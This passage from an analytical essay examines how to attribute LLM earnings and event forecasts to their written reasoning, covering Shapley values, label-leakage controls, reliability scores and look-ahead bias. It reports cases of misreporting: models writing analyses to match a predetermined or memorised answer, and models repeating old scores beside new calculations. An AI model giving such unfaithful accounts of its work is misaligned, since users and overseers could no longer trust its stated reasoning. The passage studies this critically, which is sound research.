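A leave-one-part-out test measures what a passage adds to the other passages. For the ratio analysis, this is I_V(R(ratio) → Y | R(trend), R(rationale)), or the equivalent measured in accuracy. The passage may contain much more information about Y than it adds to the others.

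Suppose two passages both report a wider margin, and a predictor is right 55 percent of the time without any text and 60 percent with either passage or both. Removing either passage leaves accuracy at 60 percent, so the test would find that neither contributes, although together they add 5 points. The test makes the opposite error when two passages are useful only in combination. If accuracy is 55 percent with either passage alone and 60 percent with both, removing either one lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the two losses add up to twice the gain from having both.

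The published figures suggest that the parts of the text both complement and duplicate each other. Leaving out the trend analysis, the ratio analysis or the rationale lowers accuracy by 1.84, 3.30 or 0.07 points, respectively. These losses total 5.21 points, more than the 3.45 points by which the full text beats a constant answer, so the parts seem to complement each other. The corresponding losses in AUC are 0.41, 2.33 and 0.06 points. They total only 2.80 points, while the full text gains 14.22 points over the 50 percent of a constant score, so by this measure most of the signal is available from more than one part. The small losses for the rationale therefore don't prove that it contains little signal.

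### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among several players, and it applies equally well to passages. Add the parts one at a time, record how much each raises the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. If v(S) is the score of a predictor that receives the set of parts S, and there are n parts, the share of part i is

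φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that don't contain i. With three parts, arriving first has a weight of 1/3, arriving last has a weight of 1/3, and each of the two ways of arriving second has a weight of 1/6. A leave-one-part-out test uses only the last arrival. The shares always add up to the total gain, and two passages that duplicate each other receive equal shares, 2.5 points each in the example of the wider margin.

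The calculation for the earnings text needs eight scores. Kim and colleagues published the score for all three parts together and the scores for the three pairs. They did not publish scores for single parts, so these are invented: 55.6 percent for the trend analysis, 57.0 percent for the ratio analysis and 55.6 percent for the rationale. A constant answer's score of 55.5 percent can serve as the score for no text.

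| Order of arrival | Trend adds | Ratio adds | Rationale adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, ratio, rationale | 0.10 | 3.28 | 0.07 |
| Trend, rationale, ratio | 0.10 | 3.30 | 0.05 |
| Ratio, trend, rationale | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| Ratio, rationale, trend | 1.84 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| Rationale, trend, ratio | 0.05 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| Rationale, ratio, trend | 1.84 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.97 | 2.40 | 0.08 |

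In the first row, the trend analysis raises accuracy from 55.5 to 55.6 percent, the ratio analysis raises it to 58.88, and the rationale raises it to 58.95. The three averages add up to 3.45 points.

How much do the invented scores matter? The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Invented accuracy of trend, ratio and rationale alone | Trend share | Ratio share | Rationale share |
|---|---|---|---|
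| 55.6, 57.0, 55.6 | 0.97 | 2.40 | 0.08 |
| 55.6, 55.6, 55.6 | 1.20 | 1.93 | 0.32 |
| 55.6, 57.0, 59.0 | 0.40 | 1.83 | 1.22 |

The ratio analysis has the largest share in every row, although its size varies. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other shows how secure its lead over the trend analysis is:

φ(ratio) − φ(trend) = ½ [v(ratio) − v(trend) + 1.46],

where 1.46 is the difference between the published scores without the trend analysis and without the ratio analysis (57.11 − 55.65). The lead disappears only if the trend analysis alone beats the ratio analysis alone by more than 1.46 points.

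Second place is less certain because, in the last row, the rationale alone reaches 59 percent and overtakes the trend analysis. This would be strange for an ideal predictor, which could never do worse with two parts than with one of them. But it could happen with a real network if the rationale states GPT-4's forecast and other text makes that forecast harder to detect.

The credit may be divided much more evenly when it is measured in AUC. If each part alone had an AUC of 61 percent, another invented figure, the shares would be 4.5 points for the trend analysis, 5.4 for the ratio analysis and 4.3 for the rationale. The rationale would then get nearly a third of the credit, although leaving it out lowers the AUC by only 0.06 points.

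Training a network on each of the three parts alone would replace the invented numbers with measured ones. But the shares would still depend on how the researchers divide the text. Splitting the ratio analysis into its calculations and its interpretation would give four parts and sixteen scores, and could change the other shares. The shares also describe the small network's accuracy, so we can't use them to determine which passage influenced GPT-4's own forecast.

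### Explanations that give away the answer

A passage can also receive its share of the credit because it reveals GPT-4's forecast, which is right about 60 percent of the time. Researchers who study explanations of question-answering models have developed several controls for such label leakage. They sometimes use "label" to mean the model's answer F and sometimes the correct answer Y, and the difference matters when applying their methods to forecasts.

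Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a second model, the simulator, to guess the first model's answer F. They recorded whether it guessed correctly from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. Their measure, LAS, is

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LASₖ = average of (1[F | X, R] − 1[F | X]) in group k.

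The symbol 1[F | X, R] equals 1 if the simulator predicts F correctly from X and R, and 0 otherwise. Group 1 contains the leaking explanations, and group 0 contains the rest. Both groups count equally, regardless of size.

The adjustment made a large difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Given one method's explanations, the simulator guessed 99.97 percent of the answers correctly, but the LAS score was only 4.34 points, with a margin of error of 4.12. Human explanations scored 4.31. They also leaked the answer in about 97 percent of cases on this task and 85 percent on a set of commonsense questions. Hase and colleagues don't consider an explanation bad just because it leaks the answer, since a good argument often makes its conclusion obvious. Crowd workers' ratings of explanations depended more on whether the explanation leaked the answer than on its LAS score.

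LAS is less reliable for yes-or-no forecasts because a simulator given an empty explanation still guesses right about half the time, so many passages would count as leaking by luck. Hase and colleagues also tried sorting explanations by the simulator's calibrated probability, which would suit earnings forecasts better. With either method, leaking and non-leaking passages may still come from different kinds of company. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026), which sorts reasoning traces by leakage in a different setting, warns that comparing groups formed after the text is written does not identify the causal effect of leakage.

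In *REV* (2022), Chen, Brahman and colleagues took a different approach. They built a baseline sentence b that merely combines the question with the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measured how much the explanation r adds to it:

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

The models g and g′ both receive the baseline sentence and assign a probability to the answer y, but only g also receives the explanation. On commonsense questions, sentences that only restated the answer had low REV scores but high scores on LAS and on a simpler measure of accuracy. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges.

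A high REV score does not mean that the answer is right. When Chen and colleagues tested chain-of-thought explanations from GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, explanations of wrong answers scored about as well as explanations of right ones. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59 percent compared with 77 percent) but had a higher average REV score (0.99 compared with 0.92).

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that the baseline sentence may already settle the answer, which leaves nothing for the explanation to add. They try instead to make the evaluating model ignore the leaking words, in three stages:

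1. Train a small, crude model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words on which it relies most. Such a model is too simple to follow an argument, so these words are probably shortcuts.
2. Use another model to rewrite those words as if each possible answer were the label, while the question and the true answer stay the same.
3. Train the evaluating model on the original and rewritten explanations together, with a penalty if its best predictor differs from one version to another.

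The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the first probability comes from the model trained in this way and the second from a model that isn't given the explanation. Jiang and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning to compare the score with REV and with a version of their method that lacks the three safeguards.

| Explanation | No safeguards | REV | RORA |
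|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human-written facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. Without safeguards, stating the answer raised the score more than fivefold. RORA gave the human facts almost the same score with and without the answer. Its scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV. That correlation is still modest, and RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true. On a second set of questions, where the possible answers differed each time, REV also gave low scores to sentences that only restated the answer.

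RORA's first stage is poorly suited to earnings analyses. Words such as "improving" or "weak" reveal the forecast but also summarise the analysis, so removing them would remove some of its substance.

Newer work confirms that leakage easily distorts such scores. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced class names such as "surgeon" with neutral labels, so that a simulator would have to rely on the explanations. They then added a trivial explanation that only named the original class. It scored higher than every real method in their comparison, and they recommend including such a baseline whenever the labels are hidden.

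Other researchers look for where the answer appears. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) marks the earliest segment of a reasoning trace that states the correct answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) recalculates how useful partial traces are to another model, giving no credit to those that leak the answer. Its leak detectors had F1-scores between 0.70 and 0.82 on hand-labelled sentences, so they miss some leaks. Detection would be harder in an earnings analysis, where "increase" may refer to sales, debt or next year's profit.

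*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. A predictor reads the model's explanation of one answer and then guesses its answer to a related but altered question, so repeating the first answer helps less. This measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, without using the outcome Y.

### One control applied to the earnings forecasts

REV is the easiest of these controls to adapt. The baseline should contain GPT-4's forecast F, while the networks predict the actual outcome Y. The objection from Jiang and colleagues then loses its force, because F is wrong about 40 percent of the time and leaves plenty for the text to explain. To test the ratio analysis, a researcher would proceed as follows:

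1. For each company, collect the accounts, GPT-4's one-word forecast and a separate embedding of each of the three passages.
2. Train a baseline network on the accounts, the forecast, the trend analysis and the rationale, with zeros in place of the ratio analysis. As in the original test, use only the previous five years.
3. Train a second network of the same design with the ratio analysis included.
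4. For each company in the test year, take the probability that each network assigned to what actually happened, and subtract the baseline's log probability from the second network's.
5. Average the differences over all companies.

Suppose GPT-4 forecasts an increase for 100 companies, and earnings rise at 60 of them. The baseline network gives each company a probability of 0.60, for an average loss of 0.971 bits. The second network, which also receives the ratio analysis, gives 50 companies a probability of 0.68 and the other 50 a probability of 0.52. Earnings rise at 34 companies in the first group and 26 in the second, so the average loss falls to 0.952 bits. The ratio analysis adds 0.019 bits beyond the forecast, although both networks still predict an increase for all 100 companies and are right 60 percent of the time. If the second network used the passage only to recover the word "increase",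 its loss would not fall, because the baseline network already has the forecast.

The one-word forecast doesn't show how strongly GPT-4 favoured it, so the ratio analysis could still get credit for a confident tone. Kim and colleagues recorded several signs of confidence that belong in a stricter baseline. Forecasts were right 63.15 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where GPT-4 gave its tokens the highest average log probability, about 4.6 points more than in the lowest quarter. They were right 62.03 percent of the time when GPT-4 predicted a large change and 60.22 percent when it predicted a small one. If the ratio analysis still helped after these measures were added to the baseline, it would contribute something beyond GPT-4's stated verdict.

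Another baseline would contain the ratios, computed directly from the accounts. If adding the text to this baseline did not improve accuracy, the text would be useful only for its arithmetic. Existing results make that unlikely. The network with 59 accounting variables, many of them ratios, was right 60.45 percent of the time, only 0.33 points more than the network with items from the two statements. Adding GPT-4's text to those items raised accuracy by 3.04 points. The useful part of the text may therefore be its interpretation or the forecast it reveals.

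### Length, wording and the choice of embedding

A longer passage gets more weight in an average over chunks, and cutting the passages to equal length would reduce this effect. Length may also predict earnings itself, for example if GPT-4 writes more about companies in trouble. Training a network on only the number of tokens in each passage would test this.

Leaving out a passage can also change the size of the network, which has 2,304 inputs with three separate embeddings and 1,536 with two. A better comparison keeps the size fixed and replaces each ratio analysis with one from another company, matched on year, approximate length and GPT-4 forecast. The replacement preserves the usual style and the likely direction of the forecast but breaks the link to the company's own ratios. If the network did as well with the swapped passages, its accuracy could not have come from anything specific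 to the company.

The effect of stock wording can be checked with a simpler predictor that uses only weighted word counts. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) applied this check to artificial logic puzzles. Simple text features scored 0.640 on puzzles with familiar sentence patterns but only 0.381 after heavy paraphrasing, which means that much of the apparent skill came from the patterns. For the earnings text, a word-count model that matched the BERT-based network would suggest that a few favourable or unfavourable words are enough to achieve the same performance. Replacing every figure with a placeholder would test whether the numbers matter.

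Any score depends on the embedding and the network, because they determine which information is usable. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their evaluating model with a larger one of a different type, the score of the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. With both models, the facts scored well above explanations that only restated the answer. To check whether the ratio analysis's lead in the earnings test depends on BERT, researchers could repeat the test with several embeddings, including some that represent numbers better than BERT does, and with several training runs for each.

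## Comparing the stated analysis with forecast errors

A human reader can't interpret the numbers in an embedding. Other researchers score features of the analysis that a reader can check, such as which ratios the model named or how well it combined its evidence, and compare the scores with the accuracy of the forecasts. If forecasts with high scores have smaller errors, the scores help predict which forecasts will be more accurate. This doesn't show that better analysis caused the better forecasts, because the company or event being analyzed affects both the written analysis and the difficulty of the forecast.

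### Three sentences and three metrics

In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies. The figures below come from the October 2025 version. For each release, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the text and ten financial statements covering recent years and quarters. The model had to pick the three sentences most useful for predicting earnings, then calculate and name three financial metrics other than earnings per share. Finally, it had to forecast the next year's earnings per share and state its confidence from 0 to 1.

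The forecast here is an amount, so the researchers measured its error as a share of the stock price:

error = |forecast − actual earnings per share| / share price.

If the model forecasts earnings of $3 per share for a company that earns $2 per share and whose shares cost $40, the error is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The median error in the study was also 2.5 percent, but the mean was 7.6 percent because some forecasts were very far off.

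In this test, GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts implied the right direction 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for human analysts. Li and colleagues note that this result doesn't support Kim and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 beat the analysts. They suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of sample, period, task, and outcomes that the model had already seen in training.

The researchers compared the chosen sentences with the average sentence in the same release. They measured readability with the Gunning fog index, which rises with longer sentences and longer words, and measured tone by counting positive and negative words. They also counted how many of the model's three metrics were among the three that analysts most often forecast for that company and quarter.

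This count, from 0 to 3, is a loose measure. GPT-4 Turbo most often named net profit margin (72 percent of cases) and return on equity (68 percent), while analysts focused on revenue, operating profit and net income. Yet the average overlap was almost two out of three, so the matching must treat related measures, such as net margin and net income, as the same. The count shows whether the model covered the same broad topics as analysts, not whether its calculations were correct.

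Li and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how the error changes with one feature while the other included features stay constant. The table gives the change in error, relative to the mean, when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The two figures for shared metrics come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its rounded coefficients.

| What the model selected | First regression | With all controls |
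|---|---|---|
| More metrics shared with analysts | −16.8% | −5.6% |
| More readable sentences | about −11% | about −11% |
| More forward-looking sentences | about −5% | no clear link |
| More negative sentences | about +13% | about +15% |

The paper's main result, the 16.8 percent for shared metrics, comes from a regression that leaves out company size and the number of analysts. When these are included, the readability and tone of the chosen sentences are more strongly linked to accuracy than the metrics are. The link with forward-looking sentences was already weak, and it disappears when the regression includes the general character of the press release. Companies that publish a lot of guidance about the future are easier to forecast, whichever sentences the model picks from their releases.

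Even the fullest regression explains only about 11 percent of the variation in errors. These features therefore help somewhat in predicting which groups of forecasts are more accurate on average, but very little in predicting the accuracy of any single forecast.

### Whether some companies are simply easier

A large company with steady profits and detailed accounts is probably easy both to analyse and to forecast. GPT-4 Turbo might name the standard metrics for such a company and make a small error, even if the metrics had no influence on its forecast. Li and colleagues recognise this problem and split their sample by company size. Their averages suggest that the characteristics of the companies explain much of the link between shared metrics and accuracy, although they conclude that the link isn't due to those characteristics. The last two columns below are calculated from the published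 figures.

| Shared metrics | Releases | GPT's mean error | Small companies | Large companies | Analysts' mean error | GPT's error ÷ analysts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 11.7% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1,881 | 10.1% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2,785 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2,166 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.8 |

Over the whole sample, the mean error is 48 percent lower with three shared metrics than with none. Among large companies alone it is only 14 percent lower, and among small ones slightly less than that. Nor does it fall steadily within either group. The overall drop is so much larger because the mix of companies changes. If s is the share of small companies among the cases with no shared metrics, then

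11.7 = 12.6 × s + 5.0 × (1 − s), so s = 0.88.

The same calculation for three shared metrics gives 0.27. Small companies, which have much larger forecast errors, make up nearly 90% of the first row and about a quarter of the last.

The analysts' own errors are also smaller where GPT-4 Turbo named more of the analysts' metrics, although nothing the model wrote in this study could have affected their forecasts. With one, two or three shared metrics, the model's mean error is a little under twice the analysts'. This ratio is clearly different only in the 4 percent of cases with no shared metrics.

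Some of the pattern remains among large companies, where the model's error falls from more than twice the analysts' error with one shared metric to about 1.7 times with three shared metrics. But among small companies, the ratio rises slightly.

Li and colleagues make a similar comparison by subtracting the analysts' error from the model's and repeating the regressions. Shared metrics, readable sentences and a less negative selection are still associated with a smaller gap, but more weakly. Subtraction removes the effect of a company's difficulty only if that difficulty adds the same amount to both errors. If the model's error is always twice the analysts', the errors might be 4 and 2 percent for an easy company and 12 and 6 percent for a hard one. The gap then grows from 2 to 6 percentage points, even though the model did equally well relative to the analysts in both cases. Dividing one error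 by the other, or using logarithms, would handle this better.

The regressions that explain forecast errors also omit some likely causes of difficulty. They don't control for the past volatility of a company's earnings, the number of line items in its accounts, or how closely the first digits of the figures follow Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real-world numbers. Li and colleagues found that the model used more of the same metrics as analysts when the accounts had more line items and when the figures followed Benford's law more closely. They interpret both as signs of good disclosure.

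On the other hand, the controls could remove too much. Large companies generate more public commentary, and GPT-4 Turbo may have learned how to analyse them from that commentary. Company size would then partly reflect good analysis that the count of shared metrics misses, as Li and colleagues suggest. In that case, the remaining 5.6 percent would understate how much the quality of the analysis matters.

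Li and colleagues repeated their main tests with a later model, GPT-4o, and with a longer prompt based on the training of professional analysts. They also tried forecasts for the next quarter and a different definition of earnings. The main links reappeared each time, so they don't depend on one model or prompt. But a company that is easy to forecast remains so when a different model analyses it, so these checks can't rule out the rival explanation. The researchers say they are not making causal claims, and only an experiment that changes the model's selection for the same company could support one.

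They argue that the selections capture meaningful aspects of the model's reasoning, because the model's justifications for its choices often contain words such as "revenue", "growth" and "margin", which are established subjects in earnings forecasting. These words make the justifications plausible, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness, since a justification invented afterwards would contain them too.

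### A score for deciding when to trust a forecast

A feature doesn't need to cause accuracy to be useful as a warning sign. Li and colleagues therefore combined their measures into a reliability score from 0 to 7, which they intend above all for investors without much expertise. A forecast receives:

- one point each if the chosen sentences are more readable, more forward-looking and more positive than the average sentence in the release;
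- one point for each metric shared with analysts, up to three;
- one point if the model's stated confidence is above 0.7, the median.

A forecast would score 4, the most common result, if its sentences were readable but negative and contained no guidance (1 point), it had two shared metrics (2 points) and its confidence was 0.75 (1 point). The mean error falls at every step up in score, from about 13 percent of the share price for scores of 0 or 1 to about 3 percent for a score of 7. It also falls at every step within both the smaller and the larger half of the companies. This is better evidence than the metrics alone provide, although each half still contains companies of very different sizes.

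The researchers built the score from patterns in 7,114 forecasts and then tested it on the same forecasts, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. A fairer test would develop the rule on some of the companies, apply it to the others and compare it with a simple ranking by size. Extreme scores are also rare, with 4.5 percent of forecasts scoring 0 or 1 and 1.9 percent scoring 7.

There is also a practical difficulty, because three of the seven points require knowing which metrics analysts forecast for the company. An investor with that information could probably also look up the analysts' earnings forecasts, which had a mean error of about 4 percent, roughly half the model's.

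There is some evidence that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, since it was more confident when more of its metrics matched those analysts used and when it chose more readable sentences. But it was also more confident when it chose longer sentences, which had no link to accuracy, and it was no less confident about periods after its training data ended, when its errors were somewhat larger.

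### Grading the reasoning behind event forecasts

Shared metrics and readability are rather crude signs of good reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked another language model to grade the reasoning directly. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions about future events from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price can be read roughly as the probability of the event. Each model tested receives the same news sources and market prices, and answers with probabilities and a short rationale.

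The researchers evaluated the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecast of 0.8 for an event that occurs scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded each written analysis from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: choosing sources, extracting evidence, combining the evidence, turning the reasoning into a probability, and recognising uncertainty. To check these grades, people rated 170 of the predictions without knowing which model had written them or how Claude had graded them. Their ratings differed from Claude's by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and at least 94 percent were within one point.

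That agreement is less impressive than it seems because most models' average grades lie between 3 and 4, so a judge who gave nearly everything the same grade would also rarely be far off. A correlation between the human and machine grades would be more informative. Random disagreements of 0.4 points largely cancel out in averages over many events, so the grades are more dependable for comparing models than for judging one forecast. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded itself, but its average grade ranked eighth out of eleven, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much.

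Apart from a few weak ones, the models differed little in how they chose sources and extracted evidence. They differed much more in how they combined the evidence and turned it into a probability. The table shows the five models that the researchers discuss in most detail. The researchers report the reasoning grades as part of experiments on 100 events, and the table gives Brier scores for those 100 and for all 1,367 events.

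| Model | Combining evidence | Average grade | Brier score, 100 events | Brier score, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.14 | 3.88 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.57 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.41 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.68 | 0.196 | 0.219 |

Among the eleven graded models, those whose reasoning received higher average grades tend to forecast better. The rank correlation between average grade and forecast accuracy, measured by Brier score on the full set, is 0.89 (calculated from the published tables). Three of the eleven models are versions of GPT-5, so the comparisons are not all independent.

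Yang and colleagues go further and attribute the gap between GPT-5 and the other models to its better reasoning. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which GPT-5 beat by 0.95 points at combining evidence. But the two models' Brier scores on the 100 events were practically the same, despite this large difference in the quality of their written reasoning.

Comparisons between whole models also have a version of the easy-company problem. A model with more knowledge and better training will probably write better and forecast better, whether or not its forecasts depend on what it writes. To find out whether the grades predict accuracy within one model, a researcher would have to compare that model's well-graded forecasts with its badly graded ones and allow for the difficulty of each event, which the market's error could measure. Market prices also complicate the comparison because every model received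 them. A model could forecast quite well by staying close to the price and then write any analysis that fitted it.

Another result suggests that the graded text had little effect on the forecasts. Yang and colleagues obtained detailed reasoning with a prompt that asked for each step. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it changed the Brier score by less than 0.01 for ten of twelve models and by less than 0.02 for the other two. They conclude that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary and didn't improve the predictions. Several of the models already reason at length before answering, so they may have had nothing to gain. But GPT-4o and the two Llama models don't, and they showed no clear benefit either. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, a stepwise prompt had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 8 points.

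### Wrong calculations and wrong forecasts

A reader can also check the reasoning for mistakes. A wrong ratio is not always a reason to distrust the forecast, because the model may still draw the right conclusion from it. The invented company's operating margin widened from 8 to 12 percent. If the model miscalculates the later margin as 10 percent, it will still conclude that the margin widened, but if it gets 6 percent, it will conclude that the margin narrowed.

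Some mistakes even cancel out. DuPont analysis breaks return on equity into three ratios:

return on equity = (net income / sales) × (sales / assets) × (assets / equity).

With a net income of $40 million, sales of $500 million, assets of $400 million and equity of $200 million, the return on equity is 0.08 × 1.25 × 2 = 20 percent. If the model misreads the sales as $400 million, the first two ratios are wrong, but 0.10 × 1.00 × 2 still gives 20 percent.

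So researchers need to test calculation and prediction separately. In *Can Large language model analyze financial statements well?*, Wang and Brorsson (2025) separately tested how accurately three language models calculated financial ratios, how well they used those ratios in DuPont analysis and in the Z-score (a weighted sum of ratios used to predict bankruptcy), and how well they predicted financial indicators from limited information. They report that the models showed both potential and limitations in numerical work.

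Even a mistake that reverses the forecast doesn't always make it wrong. Suppose that forecasts based on correct ratios are right 60 percent of the time. If a mistaken ratio turns an "increase" into a "decrease", the new forecast still has a 40 percent chance of being right. Let e be the share of analyses with a mistaken ratio, s the share of those mistakes that reverse the forecast, and a the accuracy without mistakes. The loss of accuracy is then

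e × s × (2a − 1).

If 10 percent of analyses contain a mistake and a fifth of the mistakes reverse the forecast, accuracy falls by 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Forecasts with a mistake would be right 56 percent of the time and the rest 60 percent. A study would need about 2,400 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Mistakes would probably also be more common for companies with complicated accounts, which may be harder to forecast for other reasons.

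The best available material on actual mistakes comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score each of the 35 companies in Spain's Ibex 35 index from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to beat the index over the next month. In the structured version of the task, the model had to calculate twelve measures and combine them with fixed weights, so the final score should have followed from the calculations.

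Often it didn't. The researchers found recurring mistakes in all four systems and sorted them into four groups:

- *Finding data.* One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to assess Amadeus IT Group.
- *Interpreting it.* Some treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, when it may mean that a share is cheap.
- *Calculating.* One model gave a weighted score of 0.71 when its own inputs produced 0.56.
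- *Checking and explaining.* One assigned the same default score of 0.85 to every bank.

Two kinds of mistake are relevant to whether the written reasoning produced the forecast. In one, a model showed new calculations but repeated the final score from an earlier answer. In the other, it wrote that a company's return on equity was wrong, stated the correction, and kept using the wrong figure. In such cases, a reader who checked only the visible calculation would find it correct but would not learn where the score came from.

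Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates, because the rates would depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They say that newer versions made fewer mistakes over the ten months, but that all four kinds still occurred in January 2026.

They also tested having people review the structured answers and get the models to correct them. They call this "chain-of-thought reasoning", although the term usually refers to text that a model writes without human help. For each system and kind of prompt, they bought the five highest-rated shares and bet against the five lowest-rated ones.

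| Version | Monthly return above the index | Share of stocks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Correction was associated with higher returns but not with more accurate classification. With ChatGPT, the return rose from 1.5 to 3.0 percent while accuracy fell from 56.9 to 54.3 percent. This is possible because the returns depend only on the ten most extreme ratings, while accuracy depends on all 35.

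Neither difference is very secure. Each system classified 35 shares in each of ten months, and with 350 cases the margin of error is more than 5 points even if the cases were independent. The published tests of returns compare each portfolio with the index, not the corrected portfolios with the uncorrected ones. The reviewers also corrected outdated figures, misunderstandings and arithmetic together, and may have added judgements of their own. So the study shows that models make mistakes that can change a rating, but not how often a wrong ratio leads to a wrong forecast.

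### Weights the model writes for itself

Even when every fact in an analysis is correct, the forecast depends on how much weight the model gives each one. In a football example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same ten news sources and the same market prices before Real Madrid played Al Hilal in June 2025. Both mentioned that Al Hilal's top scorer was injured and that Madrid was adapting to a new approach. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70 percent chance of winning, and Gemini gave it 79 percent. Gemini wrote that it had "heavily weighed" expert opinion, betting odds and market data, but its text doesn't show how much any of these changed its forecast.

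In *STRUX*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make explicit how much weight a model gives the facts behind its forecast. Their system forecasts how a company's shares will perform over the 30 days after an earnings call, in which executives present results and answer questions. One model condenses the call's transcript into a table of about 40 facts. A second, a version of Llama 3 trained for this task, selects the most important facts and marks each with one to three plus or minus signs. It then chooses one of five decisions, from "strongly buy" to "strongly sell", and adds a short justification.

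The best version was right on 25.55 percent of 587 calls from 2024, a modest improvement over random guessing (19.11 percent) on a hard task. GPT-4o mini, given the same table of facts, reached 20.27 percent.

In STRUX, the plus and minus signs are the model's own report of what mattered. The model generates them as text before the decision, so they can influence it, but no rule makes three plus signs count three times as much as one. The signs therefore differ from the weights in a logistic regression, where anyone can calculate how much the forecast would change with a different weight.

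The published averages make it doubtful that the model simply adds up the signs. In the cases it got right while the training data was being prepared, it selected about eight favourable facts and one unfavourable one. If each sign counts as one point, the favourable facts total 17.5 points on average and the unfavourable ones less than 2. In the paper's example, Delta Air Lines, the decision is "sell", even though the selected facts include a return to profit, recovering revenue and growing business travel, and the only unfavourable one is rising fuel costs.

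The way Lu and colleagues produced the training examples is another reason for caution. When GPT-4o mini chose the wrong decision, they told it so and asked it to reconsider its facts, their strengths and its reasoning, and to choose a different decision. They repeated this up to four times and kept only examples that ended with the correct decision. With five possible decisions, a model could reach the right one by elimination and then write facts and strengths to match. Llama 3 learned from these examples, so it may have learned which explanations go well with a decision rather than how to reach the decision from the facts. Changing a single "+++" to "+" and letting the model decide again would show whether the sign influences the decision, but they report no such test.

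## Ruling out remembered outcomes

If we attribute GPT-4's accuracy to its ratio analysis, we assume that it was not reproducing outcomes from its training data. Kim and colleagues had it forecast company earnings from as far back as 1968, and its training data, which ran to April 2023, probably included reports of many of the results. GPT-4 might have identified a company or a year from the accounts, reproduced the later earnings from its training data, and written a ratio analysis to match.

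Economists call this problem look-ahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it by splitting the outcome into two parts:

Y = μ(X) + ε.

Here μ(X) is the best forecast anyone could make from X with the information available at the time, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. A forecast F has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with ε (Cov(F, ε) ≠ 0). This correlation requires information from the future, because skill can only bring F closer to μ(X).

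### How memory gets into the ratio analysis

Suppose earnings rise at 50 of 100 companies and financial ratios have no predictive value. A model recalls the outcome for 20 of the companies and guesses for the other 80, getting 40 of those right. Its accuracy is 60 percent, about the same as GPT-4's. It then writes a ratio analysis to match each answer, describing the margin favorably when the answer is "increase" and warning about debt when it is "decrease". The trend analysis only lists changes in the accounts, and the rationale is a generic paragraph.

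A small network trained on these texts learns that praise goes with rising earnings. It is right 60 percent of the time with the ratio analysis and 50 percent without it, so a leave-one-part-out test attributes 10 percentage points of accuracy to the ratio analysis. All 10 points come from the language model's memory of the outcomes. Training the network only on earlier years, as Kim and colleagues did, keeps later outcomes out of its training data but doesn't prevent this error, because the language model's memory has already shaped the texts for the test year.

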